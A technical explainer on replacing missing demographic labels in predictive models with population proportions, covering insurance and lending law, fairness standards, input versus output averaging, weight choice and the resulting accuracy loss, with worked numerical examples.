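# Using population proportions when a model's demographic inputs are missing

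## Why group labels go missing and what can replace them

A predictive model uses facts about a person to estimate an outcome, such as the chance that a borrower will default or the cost of a driver's claims next year. Some of these models have an input for a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race whose use the law restricts or people dispute. A person's recorded value for that attribute is their group label. Such a model is written μ(x,a), where x stands for the ordinary features (age, address, medical history) and a for the group label. It estimates the average outcome among people with the same x and a. It is usually called the full model here, and insurers call its output the best-estimate price.

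A full model needs a group label for each person, but sometimes the label is missing. For example, a clinic's risk calculator may have a field for race that a patient left blank on the form. The calculator can't produce a result without a value in that field, so somebody has to decide what to enter. One option is population-proportion substitution, which uses each group's share of a whole population in place of the missing label. If 20% of the population belongs to a group, the patient is counted as one-fifth a member of it. Whether this fiction does any harm depends partly on why the label is missing and partly on how bad the alternatives are.

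### Reasons a label is absent

Group labels are often missing because nobody asked for them. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2022) points out that many large consumer-facing organisations choose, as a matter of policy, not to ask their customers for demographic information. When an organisation does ask, some people decline to answer. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on the problem, gives the examples of health-survey respondents who see no reason to state their gender, and job applicants who leave it out because the other sex dominates the field and they fear discrimination. It also cites a figure of 14% for the proportion of teenage users who share their complete profiles on Meta's platforms.

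A label can also exist without reaching the program that needs it. A hospital's registration desk may record race while the laboratory software that computes a score receives only age, sex and a test result. Sometimes the separation is deliberate. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the insurer holds the ordinary features and the claims, while an outside data company holds the sensitive attributes only in a form with random noise added to protect privacy.

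### What the law bars, as of late 2026

Insurance in the European Union is the simplest case. Directive 2004/113/EC, known as the Gender Directive, prohibits insurers from using gender as a rating factor, and Zhang and colleagues still list it among the constraints on insurers in June 2026. As they describe it, the ban applies to using the information, so an insurer may well know a customer's sex but must price the policy as if it didn't.

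American lenders also face limits on what they can ask. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars creditors from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of the federal bank regulator's manual for its examiners, lists the exceptions. For example, a lender may collect the information where monitoring rules require it or for a self-test of its own lending, and an application form may offer an optional title such as Ms. or Mr. Outside such exceptions, a creditor may not consider these characteristics, or the fact that an applicant declined to state them, in any aspect of a credit transaction.

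Regulation B changed in 2026, though not on this point. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, issued a final rule on 22 April, with an effective date of 21 July according to the GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its discriminatory results. It also narrowed the prohibition on discouraging applicants and stopped lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for a special purpose credit programme. Two organisations sued on 29 October to reverse those changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them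 with the Legal Defense Fund.

None of this changes the limits on asking for demographic data. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* still gives creditors a general freedom to request information, subject to the restrictions in that section. One lawful reason for asking has probably narrowed. The FDIC lists special purpose credit among the grounds for collecting such data, but a programme that can no longer select by race or sex has little reason to record them. Diana and colleagues state that using race as an input to a consumer lending model is illegal in the United States. On that reading, a lender has no full model with a race input to which population proportions could be applied.

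European data protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, but Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act exceptionally allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a. The new article keeps the permission for these providers and extends it to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to the preamble, the permission was extended because bias can arise there too, for instance in tools that score applications for public permits or licences. Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias in these further cases.

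The conditions require that processing be strictly necessary and that no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can do the job. The holder must protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, may not let other parties access them, and must delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The limits on sharing and retention also cause labels to go missing. A developer who has lawfully used patients' ethnicity to correct a model cannot keep those labels or pass them to the hospital that will run it. The permission covers work on bias but not day-to-day scoring. It also does not cover sex, since the special categories listed in the annotations to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* include racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, health and sexual orientation, but not sex.

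### Where in a model's life the label is missing

The examples from here on use an invented population small enough to check by hand. It has 1,000 people, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. They live in two districts, N and S, and district is the only ordinary feature recorded.

| District | People in A | People in B | True risk, A | True risk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 100 | 150 | 20% | 30% |
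| S | 700 | 50 | 10% | 20% |

In both districts, the risk is ten percentage points higher for group B. This gap is the group effect, Δ(x), which is the difference between the full model's predictions for two people with the same features but different group labels.

Suppose the training data contain districts and outcomes but no group labels. The developer can see that 26% of N's residents had the outcome (20 people from A and 45 from B, out of 250) but can't tell how the 26% divides between the groups. The risks could be 20% for A and 30% for B, 26% for both, or 11% for A and 36% for B. No full model exists in this situation, so there are no group-specific predictions to weight, and knowing that B makes up a fifth of the population doesn't help. Much of the research on missing demographics deals with this situation. Many of the methods that Wang and colleagues review alter the training data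 or the training procedure, for example to protect the people for whom the model performs worst, without knowing who belongs to which group. Zhang and colleagues have the outside company that holds the noisy labels fit a separate model for each group, then return the prices to the insurer.

The problem is different when the developer had labels but the user has none. For example, volunteers in a research study may have stated their race, but the clinic that adopts the resulting formula doesn't record it. All four risks in the table are then known, but the clinic doesn't know which column applies to a given patient. Population proportions can help here because the full model exists.

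Population proportions can also help when the label is missing for only some people, but those people may not resemble the population. Suppose there are 800 people in group A and 200 in group B, and a tenth of A and half of B withhold the label. The people without a label are then 80 members of A and 100 of B, so group B makes up 56% of them. A user who enters 20%, group B's share of the whole population, would be using the wrong proportion.

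### What can go in the empty field

Each choice open to the user gives a different answer for the same unlabelled person. The percentages below are predicted risks.

| Choice at prediction | District N | District S |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to predict | none | none |
| Assume group A | 20% | 10% |
| Assume group B | 30% | 20% |
| Blind model | 26% | 10.7% |
| Proxy imputation from district, likeliest group | 30% | 10% |
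| Proxy imputation from district, probabilities | 26% | 10.7% |
| Population proportions | 22% | 12% |

Withholding a prediction when the group label is missing avoids a wrong number, but it leaves people who didn't disclose their group, or were never asked, without a prediction. A US lender that turned applicants away for leaving out their race would also conflict with the rule against considering an applicant's decision not to disclose it.

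Using a default group is the least visible choice, since it can happen by accident when software reads a blank as zero and zero is the code for group A. All 800 members of A then receive the right prediction, and all 200 members of B receive one that is ten points too low. Defaulting to B instead makes the prediction ten points too high for all 800 members of A. Defaulting to the majority therefore gets more predictions right, but a high overall count can hide the fact that the prediction is wrong for everyone in the smaller group.

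A blind model is one that the developer fits without the group label, so that it estimates E[Y|x], the average outcome Y among people with features x. Insurers call its output the unawareness price. Removing the label doesn't remove the groups, however. By the law of total expectation, as Zhang and colleagues set out,

E[Y|x] = Σₐ μ(x,a) · P(a|x),

where P(a|x) is the share of group a among people with features x. In N that share is 60% for group B, so the blind model's prediction is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 30% = 26%. In S, where one resident in fifteen belongs to B, the same sum gives 10.7%. The district has become a stand-in for the label. A member of group A who lives in N has a true risk of 20% and receives 26% because most of the neighbours belong to B. The actuarial literature calls this indirect discrimination.

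Still, there is a good argument for the blind model. Across all of N's residents, 26% have the outcome, and no other single number for the district fits them better. That makes 26% the best estimate for anyone who knows only the district and cares only about accuracy.

Proxy imputation estimates a person's group probabilities from other features and uses them in place of the missing label. The best-known method for race in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses surname and location. Diana and colleagues call such proxies standard practice in finance and other settings where labels are often unavailable and fairness is a concern. If the district is the only evidence, the estimated probabilities are just the district's group shares, and weighting the full model's predictions by them gives exactly the blind model's predictions. Imputation improves on the blind model only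 when it uses evidence that the blind model lacks. For example, the prediction is 29% for an N resident whose surname raises the probability of belonging to B to 90%, and 21% for a neighbour whose surname lowers it to 10%.

Many users would rather have a definite label than a probability, so they assign each person to the most likely group. In the example, this puts everyone in N into B and everyone in S into A. The assignment is right for 850 people in 1,000. For the other 150, the prediction is off by the full ten points, too high for A's members in N and too low for B's members in S. However accurate the proxy is, assigning labels also overrides the choice of some people who left the field blank on purpose.

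Population proportions give the groups the same weights in every district. Group A counts for 80% and group B for 20%, which gives 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 30% = 22% in N and 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12% in S. A user can average the model's outputs in this way or enter the shares as inputs. The two predictions differ by ten points, which is how much living in N rather than S adds to the risk of a person in either group. The blind model's predictions differ by 15.3 points, and the extra 5.3 points come from the districts' different mixes of groups. However, 22% is too low for N as a whole, where 26% of residents have the outcome.

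When only some labels are missing, substitution also gives people a reason to leave the field blank. A member of B who lives in N gets a score of 30% with a label and 22% without one, so leaving the field blank would mean paying less if premiums rise with the score. But if patients need a high score to get a scan, someone who leaves it blank could miss the scan.

### Three standards of fairness

Choosing among these numbers takes some idea of what a fair prediction is, and researchers use several that disagree.

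A model is calibrated within groups when, among the members of each group who receive a given predicted risk, the outcome occurs at that rate. If the model gives some members of group B a 30% risk, 30% of them should have the outcome, and the same applies to group A.

Demographic parity holds when predictions or decisions have the same distribution in every group. A lender satisfies it by approving the same share of applicants from group A as from group B, even if the groups default at different rates.

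Equalized odds holds when the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate are each the same across groups. The true-positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the decision flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags.

The full model meets only one of these standards, even with every label present and every risk exactly right. It is calibrated within groups by construction. It fails demographic parity because its average prediction is 27.5% for group B and 11.25% for group A. If a decision-maker flags everyone whose predicted risk is 20% or more, that includes all of B but only the residents of N in A. The true-positive rate is then 100% in B and 22% in A, and the false-positive rates are 100% and 11%, so equalized odds fails too. Insurers' traditional standard is actuarial fairness, under which a premium should equal the expected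 cost of the risk. This is closer in spirit to calibration than to the other two, and Zhang and colleagues give it as a reason why fairness measures from machine learning don't carry over directly to pricing.

Checking any of these standards requires group labels, as Wang and colleagues stress, so a missing label hampers the audit as well as the prediction. Auditors often use a proxy instead, but Diana and colleagues report earlier findings that a yes-or-no proxy trained to minimize classification errors can still give a badly biased estimate of a model's unfairness. In the invented population, the blind model's average prediction is 22.2% for the true members of B and 12.6% for those of A, a gap of 9.6 points. An auditor who uses the proxy that is right 85% of the time compares everyone in N with everyone in S and reports a gap of 15.3 points, which is more than 50% too large. If the auditor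 instead counts each resident of N as 60% B and each resident of S as one-fifteenth B, the estimate is 9.6 points, the true gap. This agrees with earlier work, cited by Diana and colleagues, showing that when a proxy uses the same features as the model under audit, the true group probabilities give an unbiased estimate of the gap in demographic parity. Diana and colleagues report no such general guarantee for false-positive and false-negative rates, and their own proxies need training data that includes group labels.

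## How population proportions are put into a model

Population-proportion substitution starts from a full model that somebody has already fitted to records with group labels. It leaves the model as it is and changes only how a user gets a prediction out of it. The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the full model μ(x,a) to past records that hold the ordinary features, the group label and the outcome.
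2. Choose a weight P*(a) for each group, so that the weights add up to one. Each group's share of some population is the usual choice.
3. For a new person, run the model once per group, changing the label each time and leaving the features x alone.
4. Multiply each prediction by its group's weight and add the results.

In symbols, the prediction is

h*(x) = Σₐ μ(x,a) · P*(a).

The new person's own label appears nowhere in the sum, so a blank field does no harm to the calculation.

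The procedure comes from economics. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed it for models that set prices or decide who is eligible for a programme, and illustrated it with data on job seekers. They worried that features such as zip codes can stand in for race, and wanted to remove that effect without dropping the features, which would lose more accuracy. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, gave insurers the formula above. They describe Pope and Sydnor's procedure as essentially the same as theirs, and add a justification from probability theory and several ways to correct total premium income.

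Both works deal mainly with labels that a firm may not use, whereas a clinic with a blank field would use the label if it had it. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the weights may need to differ. An insurer that must ignore sex wants a price that contains no guess about the customer's sex, while a clinic usually wants the best guess it can get.

### How the weights differ from a blind model's

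As the previous section showed, a blind model averages the same group predictions with the weights P(a|x), which change with a person's features, so it in effect infers the label from x. Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example health insurance portfolio. Each cell below gives the number of claims, the exposure (roughly, the number of people insured) and the resulting claim rate.

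| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 32 / 133 = 0.241 | 4 / 24 = 0.167 | 36 / 157 = 0.229 |
| Non-smokers | 28 / 131 = 0.214 | 48 / 301 = 0.159 | 76 / 432 = 0.176 |

A blind model uses the last column, so smokers pay for 0.229 claims and non-smokers for 0.176, a gap of 0.053. Much of that gap is due to sex rather than smoking, because 85% of smokers in this portfolio are women, compared with 30% of non-smokers, and women claim more often than men whether or not they smoke.

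Women make up 44.8% of the whole portfolio. Using that share for everyone gives rates of 0.200 for smokers and 0.184 for non-smokers. The gap shrinks to 0.016, a weighted average of the gap among women (0.027) and the gap among men (0.007). Substitution also lowers the share of the total that women would pay, from 47.8% under the blind model to 45.7%, although women account for 53.6% of the claims. Their share is higher under the blind model because it adds the extra cost of insuring women to smokers' rates, and most smokers are women.

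The new weights have a practical drawback in small cells, such as the one for male smokers, which holds only 24 units of exposure and four claims. A fifth claim would raise the blind rate for smokers from 0.229 to 0.236, but it would raise the substituted rate from 0.200 to 0.223, because men now have 55% of the weight even though they are 15% of smokers. Substitution relies most on the full model where a group is rare among people with given features, which is also where the full model has the least data.

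Sometimes the data contain no examples of a combination the formula needs. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a portfolio that records education, with "girls' college" as one of the categories. No man has attended one, so the data can't be used to estimate μ(girls' college, man). The insurer could put all the weight on women, but that wouldn't work if the portfolio also had a category for boys' colleges, which no woman has attended. It could instead drop education from the model, or assume that the ratio between men's and women's risks is the same whatever college they attended, though nobody can check that assumption. A fitted model will usually return a number for an empty combination without any warning, so the user has to check for these before averaging.

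### Averaging outputs or entering the shares

The four steps above describe output averaging. A shortcut is input substitution, in which the user enters the shares directly in the label's columns (say, 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B) and runs the model once. Pope and Sydnor's version works this way. It fits a regression with every variable included, then sets the prohibited ones to their population averages when predicting. For a column of zeros and ones, that average is the share of ones.

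In a model that is linear in the group label, entering a population proportion in place of the label gives the same result as averaging the outputs for each group, weighted by the groups' shares. With group A coded as 0 and group B as 1, the model is f(x) + Δ(x) · a, where a is the label and Δ(x) is the group effect. Entering B's share p for a gives f(x) + pΔ(x). Averaging the outputs gives (1 − p) · f(x) + p · (f(x) + Δ(x)), which also simplifies to f(x) + pΔ(x). The two results are equal even if the group effect differs from person to person.

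Many models aren't linear, though. Insurers often use a log link, which means that the model adds up effects on the logarithm of the expected claims and then converts back, so that each feature multiplies the prediction. Suppose that belonging to group B triples the expected claims and that B makes up 20% of the population. Output averaging gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.40 times the baseline, meaning the prediction for group A. Input substitution gives 3 to the power 0.2, or 1.25 times the baseline. The shares have entered before the conversion, so the model takes a geometric mean of the two groups' predictions, which is never higher than the ordinary mean. The difference is trivial for small group effects and serious for large ones:

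| Group B's risk relative to A's | Output averaging | Input substitution | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.3% |
| 1.5 times | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.4% |
| 3 times | 1.40 | 1.25 | 11% |
| 10 times | 2.80 | 1.58 | 43% |

If the group effect is the same multiple for everybody, input substitution lowers every price an insurer sets by the same percentage. The insurer might not notice, because it will raise all prices again when it scales them to cover total costs. A doctor who compares a patient's risk with a fixed cut-off doesn't rescale the risk, so it stays too low.

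Input substitution also distorts the results of logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, though less at moderate risks. A logistic model that reproduces the four risks of the invented population would give 21.8% in district N and 11.6% in district S under input substitution, against 22% and 12% under output averaging. Input substitution underestimates the risk when both groups' risks are below 50% and overestimates it when both are above 50%.

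Decision trees fail more completely, because a tree fitted to labels of 0 and 1 will normally split them at 0.5, which puts an input of 0.2 on the same side as 0. Everyone without a label gets the prediction for group A, as if the user had picked the majority as the default. Combining hundreds of trees in a random forest or a boosted model doesn't help, because they all split the label in the same place. With three groups at 40%, 35% and 25%, each in its own column, no column reaches 0.5. An unlabelled person then follows the "no" branch at every split on the label, a path that no one in the training data took.

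A neural network trained on inputs of 0 or 1 will accept a proportion such as 0.2 and return a plausible output, but its training never determined what that output should be. One example is the chest X-ray classifier in *FairREAD* (Gao, Hao and Zhou, 2024). It takes three attributes coded as 0 or 1 (sex, age over or under 60, and white or non-white), and a small sub-network turns them into numbers that rescale the image data. The sub-network never received a fraction during training.

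The formulas 10 + 10a, 10 + 10a² and 10 + 10a + 100a(1 − a) all give 10% when a is 0 and 20% when a is 1, so no amount of data with labels of 0 and 1 could distinguish them. At a = 0.2, they give 12%, 10.4% and 28%, and the last of these is higher than the prediction for either group. Output averaging would give 12% with all three formulas.

The safest design has no demographic input, so the user cannot enter a fraction there. In *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) describe a network that takes only non-demographic features and returns one prediction for each group, which the user then averages. Zhang and colleagues get the same benefit from separate models for each group, and point out that anyone who has those models can compute the average without learning which group each person belongs to.

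With an ordinary model, output averaging requires one extra run per group, which seldom adds much computation. It works with any kind of model, as Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) stress in *Insurance Pricing*, in a short account for practising actuaries. When the weights are the population's own shares, the calculation is the same one used for partial dependence plots, a common tool for examining fitted models, so existing software can often do it.

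Input substitution is mean imputation, which fills each gap in a column with the column's average. Statisticians mostly warn against it because filling the gaps before fitting the model makes the column vary too little and distorts its relationships with other columns. That problem doesn't arise here, because the full model is fitted to complete labels. The bending just described is still a problem, and the average still ignores everything else known about the person. The textbook remedy is to predict the missing value from the other columns, but doing that for a group label is proxy imputation.

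Output averaging is more like multiple imputation, in which the analyst fills in each missing value many times with random draws and averages the results. If the draws follow the population shares, the averaged prediction approaches h*(x) as the number of draws grows.

### Several attributes at once

If a model uses both sex and race and both labels are missing, output averaging needs one prediction for each combination. With k attributes that each take two values, there are 2ᵏ combinations, so ten attributes need 1,024 predictions. Computers can easily make that many, but finding enough people in each combination to fit the model is harder. Gao and colleagues reduced race to white and non-white partly because their data held only 31 images from Native American patients, four of them in the test set.

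The weight for each combination of attributes should be that combination's share of the population, which you can't generally get by multiplying the separate shares. Suppose that 20% of people have attribute F, 30% have attribute G, and 12% have both. Multiplying 20% by 30% gives 6% instead of 12%, because multiplication gives the right share only if the attributes are unrelated.

| Combination | Predicted risk | True share | Share by multiplying |
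|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 62% | 56% |
| F only | 20% | 8% | 14% |
| G only | 20% | 18% | 24% |
| Both | 60% | 12% | 6% |
| Weighted average | | 18.6% | 16.8% |

The 1.8-point error arises because the effect of having both attributes is much worse than the sum of their separate effects. If F and G each added ten points and together added twenty, both sets of shares would give the same average, and the user could look up the two percentages separately.

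Input substitution alone causes this mistake, even in a linear regression. Such a model would have a column for F, a column for G and a third for their product. If a user enters 0.2 and 0.3, the software fills the third column with 0.06, and the prediction is 16.8%. That column should contain 0.12.

Often only one of the labels is missing. If a patient's form gives her sex but not her race, a clinic could use the racial make-up of the whole population or that of its women. The women's figures should be a little more accurate, but using them means treating her sex as evidence about her race. The two sets of figures will differ only slightly for most combinations of sex and race, but they may differ more when the labels are race and religion.

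### Decision thresholds

Some systems turn a score into a decision with a different cut-off for each group. Gao and colleagues fitted eight cut-offs, one for each combination of their three attributes. For each combination, they chose the cut-off at which the true-positive rate came closest to the true-negative rate, the share of healthy patients whom the classifier labels healthy. With the same trained network, the largest gap in error rates between groups, averaged over four diseases, was 0.129 with these cut-offs and 0.377 with a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone. Part of that improvement came from lowering the cut-off rather than varying it by group, since at 0.5 the classifier labelled almost every image healthy.

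A user with no group label doesn't know which cut-off applies and may average the cut-offs too, which can give the wrong decision. Suppose the cut-off is 15% for group A and 25% for group B, and someone's predicted risk is 16% as a member of A and 18% as a member of B. The person exceeds the cut-off for group A, which has 80% of the weight. But the average risk is 16.4% and the average cut-off is 17%, so the person isn't flagged. This happens because the risk is only 1 point above the cut-off for A but 7 points below it for B, which outweighs A's larger share.

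Averaging predictions makes sense because the expected outcome in a mixed population is the weighted average of the groups' expected outcomes. This reasoning doesn't apply to cut-offs, which aren't expected outcomes. Gao and colleagues' cut-offs balance two error rates given the spread of scores within one group. Substituting population proportions changes that spread, so the error rates will stay balanced only by chance.

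It is better to treat the substituted score as a new score and choose a single cut-off for it, using a labelled test set so that the user can see the error rates in each group. A user could also work out the decision for each group separately and choose the one with the larger total weight, but in a two-group population this always applies the majority's rule.

### Whose proportions to use

The formula doesn't specify which population the shares should come from. Lindholm and colleagues allow almost any weights, since any fixed set removes the guess about the label. The prediction always stays between the lowest and highest group predictions, but the choice of weights can change it a good deal within that range, as shown by the invented population of 1,000 people with 145 cases.

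| Weight on group B | Where it might come from | District N | District S | Predicted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | National share | 21% | 11% | 135 |
| 20% | The 1,000 people themselves | 22% | 12% | 145 |
| 50% | Equal weights | 25% | 15% | 175 |

The training data are the easiest source of proportions, because the developer already has them. They are also a sensible source for an insurer that prices its own customers. Lindholm and colleagues call the portfolio's own shares the most natural choice, and there are also causal arguments for it. But medical researchers often recruit disproportionately many people from a small group to measure its risks precisely. A study with 500 people from each of two groups would give each group a weight of 50%, which reflects the recruitment plan rather than any actual population.

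Taking the shares from the deployer's own clients makes the predicted total right or nearly right, but it has two drawbacks. A patient with the same medical history gets a higher score at a clinic where half the patients belong to B than at one where 10% do. Also, the more local the population, the closer the method comes to a blind model. A clinic that serves only district N would use N's own share, 60%, and predict 26%, exactly as the blind model does. If every clinic did this, people would again be scored by their neighbours' group.

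National shares avoid both problems and are easy to look up, but they can make predictions systematically too high or too low for a clientele that differs from the national population, as with the 135 cases in the table.

Equal weights treat all groups alike regardless of size, and researchers have used them in equations for lung function. They suit purposes such as setting a common reference standard, where nobody wants the largest group to define what is normal. They are poor for forecasting totals. In the invented population, using them gives a prediction of 175 cases, which is 21% too many. They also give the group predictions based on the fewest people as much weight as the others. Zhang and colleagues allow for such choices, saying that the weights may come from a "socially justified prior" instead of the population's actual make-up.

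Totals matter especially to insurers because premiums must cover claims. When the full model is additive, so that the group effect is the same for everybody, using the portfolio's own shares reproduces the total exactly, which is why the middle row of the table gives 145. Otherwise the total may be wrong. In the smoking example, the substituted rates add up to 110.77 claims, but the portfolio had 112. Lindholm and colleagues report a similar complaint that premiums from unisex life tables, which insurers make by mixing men's and women's tables, don't add up to what the separate tables would have brought in.

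They suggest several corrections. The insurer can add the same amount to everyone's rate, about 0.002 claims here. If the total were too high, though, subtracting the same amount from every price could make the smallest ones negative. Changing every price by the same percentage, here a 1.1% increase, avoids that problem.

Or the insurer can adjust the weights until the total is right. In the smoking example this means counting women as 48.3% of the portfolio instead of 44.8%. With more than two groups many sets of weights would do, and Lindholm and colleagues pick the set closest to the true shares, as measured by relative entropy, a standard gauge of how far apart two sets of proportions are. The adjusted weight for group a is proportional to

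P(a) · exp(β · ζ(a)),

where ζ(a) is the average prediction if everyone in the portfolio belonged to group a, and β is whatever number makes the totals agree. If the prices were too low, β is positive and the riskier groups gain weight. The largest increases then go to people whose predictions depend most on the missing label.

Suitable weights don't always exist. If each group's risk is higher in the district where most of its members live, the true total can be larger than any single mix of groups would produce. In that case, only the other repairs are available.

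### What a wrong share costs

Population shares are estimates, and they go out of date. With two groups, the prediction is μ(x,A) + p · Δ(x), where p is B's share and Δ(x) is the group effect, so an error of ε in the share moves the prediction by εΔ(x). If the true share is 20%, the user enters 25%, and the group effect is ten percentage points, the predicted risk is off by half a percentage point.

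With more groups, the errors in the shares sum to zero because the true and mistaken shares each add up to 100%. The prediction can therefore move by at most half the sum of the absolute errors, times the distance between the highest and lowest group predictions. If the shares are off by +4, −3 and −1 percentage points and the group predictions span ten points, the prediction moves by at most 0.4 points.

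A census that is a few years old is usually accurate enough. The main exception is a multiplicative model, where the group effect grows with the baseline. If group B's risk is three times group A's, the group effect is 4 points for someone whose baseline is 2% and 40 points for someone whose baseline is 20%. A five-point error in the population share shifts the first person's prediction by 0.2 points and the second person's by 2 points. Errors in the share therefore matter most for the people at highest risk, who are often the people the model is meant to identify.

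### When only some people disclose

Much larger errors can arise when some people give their label and others don't. In the earlier example, a tenth of group A and half of group B leave the field blank. Group B is 20% of the population, but 56% of the people without a label and 12% of those who gave one.

A user is most likely to have the 12% figure. In their paper on the multi-task network, Lindholm and colleagues say it is standard to take the shares from the part of the portfolio where the labels are known. This works only if the labelled part resembles the rest, and it would do badly here. If withholding is equally common in both districts, the 180 people without labels have 36.5 expected cases. Weights of 12% give a prediction of 28.7, the population's 20% gives 30.1, and 56% gives the correct 36.5.

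A user who knows the true make-up of the clientele, perhaps from an anonymous survey, can find the last figure by subtraction. B has 200 members and 100 of them gave a label, so the other 100 are among the blanks. National statistics work here only if the clients resemble the national population.

Which patients disclose their group depends on what the score is used for. Suppose the patients in district N want an accurate prediction because it will guide their treatment. Under population weights, a patient who leaves the field blank gets a prediction of 22%. Disclosing changes the prediction to 20% for a member of A, two points closer to the truth, and to 30% for a member of B, eight points closer. Both have a reason to disclose, but B's gain in accuracy is four times as large. If patients respond to this difference, the blanks will come mostly from group A.

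With an insurance premium, members of A still gain by disclosing, but members of B pay less by staying silent. If everyone acts on this, all of A discloses and none of B does. An insurer that keeps its 20% weight would then collect enough for 129 cases when 145 occur.

The insurer could raise the weight to match the people who leave the field blank. In the earlier example, the weight becomes 56%, which raises the figure for a blank in district N to 25.6%. The remaining members of A then have even more to gain by disclosing, so they do, and the weight rises again. Eventually it reaches 100%, and the insurer treats a blank field as an admission of belonging to B. Economists call this process unravelling. It restores the total but leaves nobody with a real choice about disclosure. A weight based on who refuses would also be hard to defend where the law forbids holding a refusal against someone,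 as Regulation B does for American lenders.

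## Theory: the cost in accuracy and in errors for each group

Replacing a person's label with population shares makes predictions less accurate, unless the label made no difference to them. For two groups and output averaging, simple algebra gives the size of the loss and each group's part of it.

Let a be 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. Write π for B's share of the population and p(x) for B's share among people with features x, which is also the probability that such a person belongs to B. The group effect is Δ(x) = μ(x,1) − μ(x,0). The three predictions are then:

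- Full model: μ(x,0) + aΔ(x)
- Blind model: μ(x,0) + p(x)Δ(x)
- Substitution: μ(x,0) + πΔ(x)

The three predictions differ only in what multiplies the group effect: the true label, a guess based on x, or a constant. The derivations assume that the full model is correct and that π and p(x) describe the people the model is applied to. The last two parts of this section drop those assumptions.

### The loss of accuracy

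The measure of accuracy here is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between outcome and prediction. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, note that the full model is the most accurate predictor by this measure. It still has some error, because a person with a 30% risk either has the outcome or doesn't. Any other predictor's error is larger by the average squared difference between its predictions and the full model's.

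For the blind model that distance is (a − p)Δ. Among people with the same x, a is 1 with probability p, so (a − p)² averages p(1 − p), and the extra squared error is E[p(1 − p)Δ²]. For any number of groups, Lindholm and colleagues give the extra error as the variance of the full model's predictions among people with the same x, averaged over the population.

For substitution the distance is (a − π)Δ. Splitting a − π into (a − p) + (p − π) helps, because a − p averages zero among people with the same x and the cross term drops out:

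E[(a − π)²Δ²] = E[p(1 − p)Δ²] + E[(p − π)²Δ²].

The first term on the right is the accuracy lost by not having the label, which the blind model loses too. The second is the accuracy lost by not guessing the label from x. It is zero if the groups are mixed in the same proportions at every x. Both terms are zero if Δ is zero everywhere, and Zhang and colleagues note that the blind and substituted prices are equal in that case.

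In the invented population of 1,000 people, Δ is ten percentage points, π is 20%, and p is 60% in district N and 6.7% in district S. The blind model's extra error is 0.6 × 0.4 × 10² = 24 squared percentage points in N and 6.2 in S. N has a quarter of the people, so the average is 10.7. Substitution adds another (0.6 − 0.2)² × 10² = 16 in N and 1.8 in S, an average of 5.3, which brings its average extra error to 16.

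An insurer can also get the blind model's figure by treating each combination of district and group as a class of customers and then merging classes. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich prove in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) that merging two classes, with portfolio shares q₁ and q₂ and average risk prices r₁ and r₂, raises the squared error by q₁q₂/(q₁ + q₂) × (r₁ − r₂)². If each merged class is charged its own average, merging A and B adds 6 within N and 4.7 within S, for the same total of 10.7. Substitution adds the other 5.3 because it charges N less than its average and S more.

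When Δ is the same for everybody, substitution's total simplifies to π(1 − π)Δ², which doesn't depend on the features x. But the blind model's error shrinks as x predicts the group better, as Lindholm and colleagues point out. If the two districts were almost completely segregated, the blind model would be nearly as accurate as the full one, while substitution would still add 16 to the error.

The 16 squared points that substitution adds correspond to a typical error of four percentage points. They add 0.0016 to the full model's Brier score (the mean squared error of predicted probabilities) of 0.1185, an increase of 1.4% that few people would notice in a report on accuracy. But most of that 0.1185 is chance that no model could remove. Compared with giving everyone the average risk of 14.5%, the full model lowers the squared error by 54.75 squared points. The blind model keeps 81% of that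 improvement and substitution keeps 71%.

The same calculation works for the other ways of filling the empty field. In the table, a plus sign means predictions are too high on average.

| Choice at prediction | Extra squared error | Average error, A | Average error, B | Predicted cases (true: 145) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume group A | 20 | 0 | −10 | 125 |
| Assume group B | 80 | +10 | 0 | 225 |
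| Blind model | 10.7 | +1.3 | −5.3 | 145 |
| Likeliest group in the district | 15 | +1.3 | −2.5 | 150 |
| Population proportions | 16 | +2 | −8 | 145 |

Substitution performs slightly worse than even crudely assigning everyone to their district's larger group. This result depends on how well the district predicts the group. The assignment is wrong for 15% of people here, and substitution would perform better if that figure were above 16%.

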